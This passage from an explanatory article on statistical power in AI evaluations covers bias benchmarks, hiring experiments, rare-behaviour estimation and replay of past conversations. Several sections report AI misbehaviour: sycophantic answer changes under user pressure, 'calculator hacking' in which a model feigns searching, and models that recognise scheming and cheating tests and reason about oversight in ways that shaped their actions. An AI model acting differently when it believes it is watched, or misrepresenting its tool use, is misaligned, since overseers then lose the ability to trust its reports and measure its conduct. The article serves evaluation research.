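Cost is one reason tests stay small. Bowyer and colleagues cite CUAD, which tests whether models understand contracts. Law students labelled its 510 contracts and experienced lawyers checked them, at an estimated cost of $2 million, or about $3,900 per contract. Detecting a half-point shift from a known 50% rate takes 78,500 cases, which would cost about $300 million at that price. Developers who test models on difficult work usually use small tests. For example, MLE Bench has 75 machine-learning competitions, and LiveBench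 averages 55 questions per task.

### Tests and experiments compared

The table below covers general tests of ability, tests of bias and several behavioural experiments. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (Jittham, 2026) measures sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user at the expense of the truth. *Like humans, language models demonstrate face-to-character biases* describes experiments in which models judged people's competence from their faces. The other experiments concern hiring. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), a model scored résumés, and in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), models chose which applicants to call back.

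Most of the minimum detectable effects assume independent cases and a comparison with a known rate of 50%. The sycophancy figure comes from Jittham's power calculation, and the figures for the paired résumé test come from its published intervals. The figure for résumé scoring assumes a comparison between two of the experiment's four groups, with 35% of candidates passing.

| Evaluation | Cases | Clusters | Minimum detectable effect |
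|---|---|---|---|
| MLE Bench | 75 | – | 16.2 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | – | 10.9 points |
| Sycophancy experiment | 200 per condition | – | about 14 points |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 12 software projects | 6.3 points |
| OpenAI's political bias test | about 500 | 100 topics | 6.3 points |
| Face-judgement experiment | 600 | – | 5.7 points |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test | 1,350 pairs | 150 topics | 3.8 points |
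| MMLU | 14,042 | 57 subjects | 1.2 points |
| BBQ | 58,492 | 325 templates | 0.6 points |
| Résumé-scoring experiment | about 361,000 | 20 jobs | 0.6 points |
| Paired résumé test, race | 24,024 pairs | 6,006 job postings | 0.3 to 0.7 points |
| Paired résumé test, gender | 48,048 pairs | 6,006 job postings | 0.2 to 0.5 points |

On the same assumptions, a test with 1,000 cases can detect a shift as small as 4.4 points, and one with 10,000 can detect a shift of 1.4. Under Wang's rule for paired comparisons, these figures are also about right for comparing two models that answer the same questions and each get half of them right.

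Wang gives smaller figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, because he calculates the smallest measured difference that would be significant. At 50% accuracy, this difference is 11 points for two models tested on separate questions and 8 points in a paired comparison. For 80% power, the true difference has to be about 15.5 points without pairing and 11 with it. Averaging many answers to each question lowers Wang's threshold to 2–4 points, which corresponds to a true difference of roughly 3–6 points at 80% power.

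### Bias benchmarks and political tests

BBQ (Parrish et al., 2022) is the largest set of questions in the table, but its 58,492 questions come from only 325 templates, about 180 per template. If questions from the same template had a correlation of 0.05, the minimum detectable effect would be 1.8 points instead of 0.6.

Each BBQ question mentions two people from different groups. One question describes a grandfather and grandson trying to book a taxi with a phone app, and asks which of them was uncomfortable using the phone. In half the questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the model should say it can't tell. For these ambiguous questions, BBQ's bias score equals the number of answers that follow the stereotype minus the number that go against it, divided by the number of questions.

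The formula for discordant pairs also gives the minimum detectable effect for BBQ's bias score. When a model names one of the two people in 1% of the 29,246 ambiguous questions, the test can detect a score of 0.16 points if the questions are independent, or about 0.38 points if the correlation within templates is 0.05. BBQ can detect such small scores only because the model rarely names either person. A model that has learned to answer "can't tell" will score close to zero however biased it would be when it had to choose. A bank's model has to choose, so its BBQ score is weak evidence of how biased its loan decisions are.

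Anthropic has reported BBQ scores in its system cards, the documents that accompany new models. An overall score close to zero could hide a bias in one category. BBQ's smallest category, sexual orientation, has 432 ambiguous questions. A model that names someone in 1% of them gives about four informative answers, too few for a significant result even if all four follow the stereotype.

In November 2025, Anthropic published a separate test of political even-handedness. Its 1,350 pairs of prompts cover 150 topics and nine kinds of task. The two prompts in each pair are requests for help written from opposing political perspectives, and a model grades whether the replies are equally good. Claude Opus 4.1 treated the sides evenly in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%. That one-point gap could easily be noise, because at scores this high a paired comparison of two models has a minimum detectable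 effect of about 1.7 points.

The share of uneven pairs, like a flip rate, does not show direction, so a tester measuring a political shift has to record which side received the better reply.

OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, with about 500 prompts on 100 topics. A model grades each reply for political bias on a scale from 0 to 1. Such scores usually vary less than yes-or-no decisions, so the table's figure of 6.3 points is probably too pessimistic. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.1, the test could detect a change from a known average if it were at least about 1.3 points on a 100-point scale. Detecting a half-point change would take about 3,140 prompts.

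### Studies that state their own power

Jittham asked six models whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fabricated, was genuine. In one condition, the user then contradicted the model's answer, whatever it was, and asked it to reconsider. The share of reviews that the models called genuine was 4 to 15 percentage points higher than without this pressure, and the increase was statistically significant for five of the six models.

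Jittham states that 200 reviews per condition give 80% power only for effects above a certain size, which is about 14 points near a 50% rate. Three of the significant increases were 11 or 12 points. All conditions used the same 200 reviews, but Jittham compared them as if the reviews were different. A paired analysis would probably have been more sensitive.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent. It gives the average increase as 12.8 points, but its results for the six models average 11.2. It also reports that under pressure 19.4% of answers changed from right to wrong and 6.1% from wrong to right. Those changes should have lowered accuracy by about 13 points, but the reported fall is 6.3. Both figures could be correct only if the models' first answers in that condition were much more accurate than in the baseline. Both discrepancies are larger than the shift in the loan example.

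In *Memory Canonicalization*, Vadnere and Lonarkar (2026) tested whether rewriting stored notes about a user more clearly makes different models interpret them the same way. Across 172 notes, the rewriting raised agreement on facts by 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. They calculate that the study could reliably detect only an increase of about 0.033 or larger, and conclude that the result is consistent with either a small real effect or no effect.

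They estimate that detecting the measured effect of 0.009 would take 10 to 15 times as many notes. But that measurement is mostly noise, with a 95% interval from −0.014 to 0.033. If the true effect is 0.033, the present sample is already large enough, and if it is close to zero, no practical sample will be large enough. For this reason, Card and colleagues advise against calculating power from the result of a single experiment.

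Vadnere and Lonarkar also checked the averages after 14, 19, 33, 43 and 108 notes. Early on, clearer wording seemed to improve agreement on facts, while labelling the emotion in a note seemed to do little. By 108 notes, this pattern had partly reversed. In the final data, the only comparison with a p-value below 0.05 concerned emotion, and it was no longer significant after correction for the six comparisons they made.

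The experiments on faces had far more trials than they needed to detect the bias. Three models made the choice that human stereotypes would predict in 88% to 96% of 600 trials. About a dozen trials would have given 80% power to distinguish 88% from an even split.

### Large résumé experiments

An and colleagues created about 361,000 résumés from the work histories, education and skills in 25,000 real ones. They gave each a name that suggested a Black or White man or woman, and had GPT-3.5 score them from 0 to 100 for 20 entry-level jobs. The qualifications were random, so any systematic difference between the groups had to come from the names.

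The smallest difference significant at the 5% level was 0.099 points out of 100, the average advantage of women and Black applicants over White men. Compared with White men, Black women scored 0.379 points higher, White women 0.223 higher and Black men 0.303 lower. A tester who looked only at the average would have missed that the model disadvantaged Black men.

These small differences could change many hiring decisions. If an employer hired everyone with a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would pass. An and colleagues estimate that Black women would be hired 1.7 percentage points more often than White men, White women 1.4 points more often and Black men 1.4 points less often. GPT-3.5 mostly gave scores in multiples of five, so an average score loss of 0.3 points could mean that about 6% of applicants dropped five points. Some of them would fall from 80 to 75 and not be hired.

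The researchers later extended the experiment to five models. They estimate in *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (VoxDev, 2025) that shifts as large as those they found in GPT-3.5 could affect about 820,000 White women, 190,000 Black women and 150,000 Black men in the US, even if employers used the models only for entry-level jobs.

Gao and colleagues achieved similar precision with far fewer résumés by using pairs. For each of 6,006 real job postings, they created four pairs of applicants who were identical except for a name that suggested a Black or a White person. Fourteen models answered "yes" or "no" to each applicant at temperature zero. A second test compared men with women, using 13 of the models and 48,048 pairs.

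The oldest model, GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, called back White applicants 2.12 percentage points more often than Black applicants. None of the newer models significantly favoured White applicants, and nine significantly favoured Black applicants. Seven of those nine gaps remained significant after correction for testing 14 models, the smallest being 0.61 points for GPT-4o-mini. In the gender test, the smallest gap that remained significant after correction was 0.41 points in favour of women, for Claude Haiku 4.5.

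The published intervals imply that the race test had 80% power to detect a half-point shift in nine of the 14 models, and the gender test in all 13. Power differed between models mainly because some changed their decisions more often than others. Gemma-4-31B gave different answers in 2.3% of the race pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B in 15.2%. Shared job postings had little effect, since the intervals account for them and are still within about 6% of the width that the discordance rate alone would give.

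A few of these results also rule out a half-point bias, at least under the conditions tested. GPT-5.4-mini favoured Black applicants by 0.14 points, with a 90% interval from about 0.43 points in their favour to 0.15 points in favour of White applicants. It therefore passes an equivalence test with a half-point margin, as does Llama-3.3-70B. GPT-oss-120b had a measured gap of 0.16 points, close to GPT-5.4-mini's, but narrowly fails the test because it changed its decisions more often.

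### Large tests that disagree

In two hiring experiments on GPT-3.5, An and colleagues found that the model scored women higher, while Gao and colleagues found that it called back men 1.92 percentage points more often. Both results were highly significant, so chance is very unlikely to explain them. The experiments used different résumés and instructions, and possibly different versions of the model. An and colleagues asked the model for a score, while Gao and colleagues asked for a yes-or-no decision, and the model accepted 91% of their applicants.

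*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) summarizes an audit by Vohra and Ravikiran in which none of the 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after correction for multiple testing. However, switching between rating and ranking the applicants had effects comparable to those of the demographic differences. A bank should therefore test its model with the instructions and answer format it will use.

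Gao and colleagues used one set of instructions throughout, so their intervals don't include variation between wordings. The intervals also don't fully include variation between names, because resampling the job postings leaves the list of names unchanged. Differences between names can have a large effect. In *Fragile preferences*, Claude 3 Haiku chose an applicant called Christopher Taylor over one called Andrew Harris in 82 of 128 comparisons (64%), although the researchers had chosen names that avoided signals of race. If they picked this pair from many as a striking example, 64% probably overstates the preference.

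### Small gaps on leaderboards

Researchers had the same problem detecting small differences in accuracy before chatbots became common. In 2020, Card and colleagues used GLUE, then a popular collection of language tests, to estimate how much a new model would have to outperform the best existing one for the comparison to have 80% power.

| Test | Test items | Best accuracy at the time | Minimum detectable effect | Average gain in papers claiming a record |
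|---|---|---|---|---|
| WNLI | 147 | 94.5% | 5.26 points | 1.72 points |
| MRPC | 1,725 | 92.0% | 1.62 points | 0.63 points |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | 97.2% | 1.02 points | 0.57 points |
| QNLI | 5,463 | 97.5% | 0.55 points | 1.31 points |
| QQP | 390,965 | 91.0% | 0.11 points | 0.36 points |

Of the GLUE tests that Card and colleagues assessed, only QQP could reliably detect a gain of half a point. QNLI almost could, with only 5,463 items, because the best models made few errors and usually agreed. Near 50% accuracy, the same number of items would give a minimum detectable effect of about 1.9 points. On WNLI, a new model would have needed a nearly perfect score for its gain to be detectable.

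They also reviewed past papers, most of which had not tested whether their gains were significant. They estimated that 46% of the comparisons had adequate power and that about 51% would have been significant if tested.

In *evalci*, which describes software for comparing model scores, Chandrahas (2026) applied a similar check to nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 questions. The models' accuracies ranged from 69.4% to 89.9%. Three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant after correction for all 36 pairwise comparisons. Those gaps were 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

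The result probably makes the ranking look less certain than it was. Only total scores were public, so Chandrahas had to compare the models as if they had answered different questions, and he describes his count of three as an upper bound. Without the correction, all three gaps would have been significant at the 5% level. If the models' answers follow Wang's rule, a paired test would have found all three significant even with the correction. But even a paired test on MMLU has only about a 50% chance of detecting a half-point gap between two models with about 90% accuracy.

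### What an undersized test does to its findings

Card and colleagues use two terms from a 2014 paper by the statisticians Andrew Gelman and John Carlin to describe how small tests can mislead. A Type M (magnitude) error is an exaggerated estimate of a real effect, and a Type S (sign) error is an estimate in the wrong direction.

The table shows how both errors shrink as a test grows, when group B is compared with a known 50% rate and the true shift is half a percentage point. The third column is the average size of the significant estimates, in either direction, divided by the true shift.

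| Applications | Power | Average exaggeration | Significant results in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 5.6% | 10.5 times | 26% |
| 5,000 | 10.9% | 3.4 times | 3.5% |
| 20,000 | 29% | 1.8 times | 0.1% |
| 78,500 | 80% | 1.1 times | almost none |

As the number of test cases grows, statistically significant results stop getting the direction of a bias wrong long before they stop exaggerating its size. With 20,000 applications, a significant result almost always identifies the favoured group correctly, but it still overstates the bias by more than 80% on average.

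If 100 teams each tested the biased model with 500 applications, five or six would find a significant shift, and one or two of those would find it in the wrong direction. If only those five or six teams published, readers would see an average bias of about 5.3 points. A bank that applied this figure to 10 million applications would expect about 526,000 extra acceptances instead of 50,000. Pooling the results of all 100 teams would cover 50,000 applications and give a reasonably accurate estimate, so testers should publish their non-significant results too.

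Pairing makes 500 cases more informative, but not enough to reliably detect a half-point shift. With 500 pairs and 4% discordance, the standard error is 0.9 points and the power to detect that shift is only about 9%. To be statistically significant, the measured shift would have to be at least 1.75 points, or three and a half times the true shift.

### The dispute over intervals for small tests

Miller recommends calculating confidence intervals from the standard error, which assumes the results are close to normally distributed. Bowyer and colleagues accept this method for tests with thousands of cases but argue that it fails for tests with fewer than a few hundred. They also argue that a test's total size can be misleading. Big Bench, for example, combines many smaller tasks, and they would analyse each one separately because questions from different tasks don't come from the same population.

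The usual 95% interval and the Wilson interval differ most when nearly every answer is the same. If a model answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, the usual interval runs from 97.0% to an impossible 101.0%, while the Wilson interval runs from 94.6% to 99.8%. If the model answers 50 of 100 correctly, the usual interval extends 9.8 points in each direction and the Wilson interval 9.6.

In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, the usual interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, averaged over true rates spread evenly from 0% to 100%. With 100 questions, it contains the true rate about 94% of the time when that rate is 50%, but only about 87% of the time when it is 98%. One of the Bayesian intervals they recommend assumes the same even spread, which gives it an advantage in this simulation. The Wilson interval doesn't assume this and also performed well, so the case against the usual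 interval doesn't depend on that advantage.

On tests with the 1,000 questions that Miller recommends, the choice between the two intervals matters little unless the results are close to 0% or 100% or come from only a few clusters. It makes no practical difference for the loan test, because with 78,500 applications and an acceptance rate near 50%, the widths of the two intervals differ by less than a ten-thousandth of a percentage point.

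The usual 95% interval can be unreliable for rare behaviour, even with thousands of test cases. If a model leaks an account number in 0.1% of replies, a sample of 3,000 replies will contain three leaks on average. The interval would then include the true leak rate only about 80% of the time, mostly because its upper limit is too low when the sample contains one leak or none.

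## Estimating rare behaviour from limited tests

Counting leaks in a few thousand replies can't measure a leak rate of one in a million. Researchers instead extrapolate from prompts that came close to causing the behaviour, run more of the prompts most likely to cause it, or replay large numbers of past conversations through a new model.

A shift of half a percentage point in loan decisions is also too small for most tests to detect. But extrapolation and oversampling don't help with a bias that affects every application slightly, because they rely on a few prompts accounting for most of the risk. Replaying past conversations gives the tester realistic cases but doesn't reduce the number needed.

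### Forecasting from near misses

If ten prompts produce no leak in a test, counting leaks cannot distinguish a prompt that would cause one once in a thousand runs from prompts that never would. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) instead measures each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that the model shows the behaviour when it answers that prompt. The paper uses the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest ones in a much larger set of prompts.

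Let $Q(n)$ be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in $n$ reaches. Jones and colleagues found that for large $n$ it roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

To find $C$ and $k$, the tester converts each probability $p$ to a score, $-\log(-\log p)$, and takes the ten highest scores. These should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high. The tester fits the line and extends it. Extreme value theory justifies this method by showing that the highest values of many distributions follow one of three patterns. One of these, the Gumbel distribution, produces a straight line on this plot.

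Suppose the tester measures 1,000 prompts. The highest leak probability is one in a million ($10^{-6}$) and the tenth highest is one in 100 million ($10^{-8}$). The size of the exponent therefore falls by a quarter, from 8 to 6, between the top 1% of prompts and the top 0.1%. If the power law holds, each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts reduces the size of the highest probability's exponent by another quarter.

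| Rarity of the prompt | Chance of a leak each time the model answers it |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 million (measured) |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million (measured) |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 (forecast) |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 (forecast) |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 in 79 (forecast) |

The tester has not seen a single leak, but can predict that some customers will write prompts that cause one fairly often.

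Running a prompt repeatedly can't measure a probability of one in 100 million. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues instead used the model's token probabilities to calculate, in a single pass, how likely it was to write one particular sentence. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, then forecast how likely the most effective prompt would be to extract a key fact about making or handling the substance. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all combinations of test size, deployment size and model they tried, the figure was 72%.

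The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the prompts. Low forecasts are the more dangerous error because a developer might rely on one when deciding to release a model.

A harmful answer can take many forms, so the probability of one specific sentence understates the risk. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 answers to each of 10,000 prompts and counted how many contained a key term. The method predicted 75% of the cases in which a prompt in the larger set produced the term more than half the time but no prompt in the small test did.

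The forecast depends on only ten prompts, so chance affects it strongly. In the example above, suppose the highest measured probability had been about three times larger, 1 in 316,000. A line through the two measured points would then put the one-in-100,000 prompt at 1 in 400 instead of 1 in 2,400. The experiments also never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and always drew the small and large sets from the same source. If customers write differently from the test prompts, or keep adjusting a prompt until it works, the forecast could be much too low.

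An estimate accurate to within a factor of ten is useful for a rare leak, where the tester may not know whether to expect one case or a thousand, but it is useless for the loan example, where the two groups' acceptance rates differ by a factor of 1.01. In another experiment, Jones and colleagues forecast how likely a model was to choose a power-seeking or otherwise undesirable option in two-choice questions under different standing instructions. The average error was 5 percentage points, ten times the shift in the loan example.

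### Oversampling the risky prompts

Importance sampling estimates a rare event's probability by running many more of the prompts likely to cause it, then reducing the weight of each result to correct for this. If $p(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in normal use and $q(x)$ is how often it occurs in the test, then

$$\Pr(\text{leak}) = \text{E}_{x \sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)} \times L(x)\right],$$

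where $L(x)$ is 1 if the model leaks and 0 if it doesn't. A prompt that is 5,000 times as common in the test as in normal use counts for one five-thousandth.

Suppose the model leaks only when a customer pastes in a bank statement. One prompt in 10,000 contains a statement, and the model leaks in 10% of those cases, so the overall leak rate is one in 100,000. A test of 1,000 ordinary prompts would probably contain no statements at all. The tester instead runs 500 prompts with a statement and 500 without, and sees about 50 leaks. Each has a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002, so the estimate is

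$$\frac{50 \times 0.0002}{1{,}000} = 0.00001,$$

which is the correct rate. Its standard error is about 14% of the rate. Getting the same precision from ordinary prompts would take about 5.3 million of them.

The tester had to know that statements were the trigger. If the model also leaks in some other situation, only the 500 prompts without a statement could reveal it. By the rule of three, they put an upper limit of just 0.6% on the leak rate on prompts without a statement, which is 600 times the rate the test seemed to measure precisely.

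*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods that find the triggers automatically. It used three very small language models and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or fragments of computer code. The task was to estimate how often a model would rank a particular token as the most likely to come next, using only about 65,500 runs of the model per method. Wu and Hilton ran 4.3 billion random inputs to establish the true probabilities, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

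Their two importance-sampling methods, which searched for inputs that raised the model's score for the target token, did better than two methods that required no search. One of the methods without search, Quadratic Logit Decomposition (QLD), splits the model's internal state into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different inputs. This turns 65,500 real states into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and QLD counts how many of these would produce the token.

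Wu and Hilton still think methods that don't search for triggers are worth developing, because some triggers are practically impossible to find. Their example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled code that nobody can work back to the input. No search would find an input that produces a particular code, but the probability of getting that code is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

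Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* and found that importance sampling often failed on the rarest tokens. The search found no input that triggered them, so the estimate was zero. The earlier scoring rule couldn't handle zeros, so Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. In practice, a tester wouldn't have those probabilities, since they are what the tester is trying to estimate.

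The choice of scoring rule also affects which method looks best. Under the earlier rule, an estimate ten times too low receives a penalty of 6.7, and one ten times too high receives 1.4. QLD tends to overestimate, so it scores well under such a rule. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both errors about equally, their new method did better on two of the three models and tied on the third. They recommend choosing a method according to which error would be worse. For example, a bank worried about leaks would probably prefer an estimate that is too high.

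Both studies cover single tokens in tiny models with random input. A leak in a letter to a customer involves many tokens and a realistic prompt, and neither study shows that the methods would work in that case.

### Splitting a rare event into stages

Parulekar and Liu use splitting, a technique that reaches a rare event through a series of more common ones. The tester needs a measure of how close each case came to the event, but doesn't have to know in advance what triggers it.

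For example, suppose a tester wants to know how often the model writes a reply of more than 10,000 words, which would be expensive for the bank. The tester runs 1,000 prompts and keeps the 100 that produced the longest replies, all over 600 words. Small changes to those prompts give a new set of 1,000 that all produce more than 600 words. The longest tenth of these replies exceed 1,500 words, and the tester builds a third set from their prompts. The longest tenth of that set exceed 4,000 words. In a fourth set, built from those, 200 of the 1,000 replies exceed 10,000 words. The estimated rate is

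$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.2 = 0.0002,$$

or one reply in 5,000.

The tester has run 4,000 prompts, and an ordinary test of that size would produce fewer than one such reply on average. If the prompts within each set were independent, the standard error would be about 18% of the rate, and an ordinary test would need about 160,000 prompts to get the same error. The actual standard error is larger because each new set consists of variations on the prompts kept from the previous one. The variations must also preserve how common different prompts are in normal use, or multiplying the shares gives the wrong answer.

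In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use splitting to estimate how often models give very long or very repetitive replies. Their method, RareTrap, needs only the model's replies, so it works on models whose internals are hidden. They tested ten open models for both behaviours, and GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 for long replies. They report estimating the probability of severe cases with as few as 200 runs. If 200 ordinary prompts produced no severe case, the tester would know only that the rate was probably below 1.5%.

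These probabilities describe prompts that RareTrap generates, so they don't predict how often customers would get such replies. RareTrap generates random points and converts each one into a string of tokens, using a second language model's map of which tokens are related. This lets it vary the prompts in small steps, but the probabilities change when a different model supplies the map. Eshra and colleagues say the results are for comparing models under the same conditions, not for estimating rates in real use.

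### Concentrated and evenly spread bias

These methods can help with the loan example only if the bias is concentrated in a few applications. An average shift of half a percentage point could mean that the model favours group B by half a point on every application, or that it favours group B by 50 points on 1% of applications, perhaps those that mention a religious charity, and treats the rest equally.

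The table shows how many pairs a test needs in each situation. The calculations assume that the decisions differ in 10% of pairs, except in the strongly affected 1%, where they differ in half the pairs, always in favour of group B.

| Share of applications affected | Shift in those applications | Pairs needed from all applications | Pairs needed from affected applications only |
|---|---|---|---|
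| 100% | 0.5 points | 31,400 | 31,400 |
| 10% | 5 points | 31,400 | 310 |
| 1% | 50 points | 32,600 | 15 |

If the tester knows which 1% of applications the bias affects, 15 pairs are enough. If the tester doesn't know but can read the model's probabilities, a random sample of 299 applications has a 95% chance of including at least one from the affected 1%, and a 50-point gap between its two versions would be obvious. The tester would then need to find out how common such applications are to estimate how many of 10 million decisions the bias would change.

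If a bias is spread evenly across applications, the tester cannot make the shift larger by choosing which ones to test. Importance sampling reduces noise the most when the tester draws each kind of case in proportion to its frequency multiplied by the square root of its average squared result. For a leak, that average is the leak probability, which may differ by a factor of a million between prompts. For a pair of loan applications, it is the chance that the two decisions differ. If that chance is the same for every pair, importance sampling cannot improve on ordinary random sampling.

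The earlier plan that tested extra borderline applications used a form of importance sampling, and it reduced the number of pairs by only 14%. In the bank-statement example, importance sampling reduced the number of prompts by a factor of about 5,300.

Forecasting has a similar problem, because it relies on the most extreme cases, and a bias that shifts every case equally barely changes them. Suppose the tester reads the exact probabilities for 1,000 pairs, and the gap between the two versions follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 5 points. With no overall bias, one pair in 1,000 would favour group B by more than 15.5 points. A half-point bias towards group B would raise that threshold to 16.0 points. The largest gap in a sample of 1,000 typically varies by about 1.8 points between samples, which hides the half-point difference. But the average gap has a standard error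 of only 0.16 points, so the same 1,000 pairs are enough to detect the bias. The loan test therefore benefits from measuring each application's probability, but not from extrapolating to the extremes.

Splitting could find the applications that the model treats most unequally, using the size of the gap as the measure of severity. That would be useful because a few large gaps might lead to complaints, but it wouldn't show whether the model favours group B on average.

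### Replaying past conversations

A developer with records of past conversations can test a new model on real user requests, a method Williams and colleagues call deployment simulation. They take a random sample of the conversations, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader labels the replies, and the share that show a behaviour is the forecast of how often the new model will show it. After release, they run the same grader on real conversations to check the forecast.

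They tested this on the same 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including inventing facts and producing disallowed sexual content. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the research, gives the median error as a factor of 1.5. If the true rate is 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 7 or 15 in 100,000.

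Replay was most useful when a rate changed substantially. Among behaviours whose rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases. The company's usual test, built from prompts that had caused trouble before, got 7 of the 13 right. Replay was more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like its predecessor for 11 of the 20 behaviours, but its average score over all 20 was no better. Williams and colleagues had registered the prediction that replay would win this comparison, and they report that the data didn't support it. They also say they improved the method and revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, though before looking at the results.

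The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the forecast. In 200,000 conversations, the forecast rate would produce about 3 cases and the real rate about 70, so chance can't explain the gap.

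To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and the users' requests were the same, so any difference from the real rate had to come from the replay system. This difference accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the biggest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main reason was that the replay generated text with different software from the live service, a problem they say they have since fixed.

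Tool responses are hard to reproduce because web search results or a company's files may have changed since the original conversation. Using live systems instead could let an untested model cause the harm the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. When a model was shown a real session and a simulated one and asked which was real, it at first chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. After they gave the imitating model the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

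Outsiders can't replay a company's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. They replayed 100,000 of them through each of three models. The resulting estimates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 using recent private conversations. The WildChat estimates correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave less in about 64% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing.

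### How rare a behaviour replay can detect

Williams and colleagues also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none in GPT-5.4's real conversations above a rate of about 0.003%. They derived this threshold from the size of the sample, about 700,000 conversations, and three assumptions: the search notices any new kind of misbehaviour that occurs at least ten times, at most ten new kinds exist, and the total chance of missing any of them may be no more than 5%. That leaves 0.5% for each kind, so the threshold $\theta$ is the rate at which

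$$\Pr[\text{fewer than 10 cases in } 700{,}000] = 0.005.$$

The solution is a rate of 20 / 700,000, or 0.00286%, which would produce 20 cases on average. The rule of three would give 0.0004%, but it covers a single known behaviour and assumes the search would detect even one case.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that the search never misses a behaviour with ten or more cases. The main evidence for this assumption is that the search found calculator hacking when run on older data, but that behaviour was fairly common. If the search detected only behaviours with at least 100 cases, the threshold would be about 0.018%.

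OpenAI gives a different limit for the forecasts made before release, saying that they can't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than one in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a sample of 200,000 messages would contain one case on average and have a 37% chance of containing none. Detecting a change in the rate takes more data than observing one case. With 200,000 conversations from each of two models and a starting rate of 10 in 100,000, the rate would have to roughly double for the test to have 80% power.

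A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. For such failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations likely to cause them and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, which is importance sampling again.

### Replaying loan applications

A bank could test for bias by replaying its own past applications. Public or company-wide replays would be of little use to the bank. Williams and colleagues excluded business accounts and software that calls the model directly, which is how a bank would probably use the model. They also automatically removed identifying information, which for a loan test could include the names that signal an applicant's group.

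The bank would submit each past application twice, once marked as group A and once as group B. With 10% discordance, detecting a half-point shift takes 31,400 pairs, the same as with invented applications. But a bank with 100,000 past applications has more than enough. They also come from different customers, so the test avoids much of the clustering that templates cause. Changing the marker is harder in a real application than in a template, because the applicant's group may also show in an address, an employer or an attached letter.

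If the bank compared the replayed acceptance rate for one group with the real rate for the other, the typical forecasting error, a factor of 1.5, would be far too large. Even a mismatch in the replay system that changed acceptance rates by a relative 1% would look like the bias in the loan example. As with a model update, the bank can avoid most of this problem by comparing two versions of the same application within one replay, unless the mismatch changes how the model responds to the group marker.

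### When a model can tell that it is being tested

Replaying real conversations also makes it harder for a model to tell a test from normal use. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read conversations and classify each one as a test or real use. They also checked how often the model's written reasoning in those conversations mentioned how its work would be monitored or scored.

| Source of the prompts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
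|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 76.03% |
| SWE-bench software problems | 100% | 29.06% |
| AIME competition maths | 99.93% | 1.46% |

The classifier seems to have relied mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular filename. The real conversations it mistook for tests often came from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

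A model that can identify a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave differently in one. The maths problems were almost always recognizable as tests, but the model rarely mentioned oversight in its reasoning about them. It usually did mention oversight in the tests for scheming and cheating, and according to the researchers' monitoring model, these thoughts often influenced the tested model's actions.

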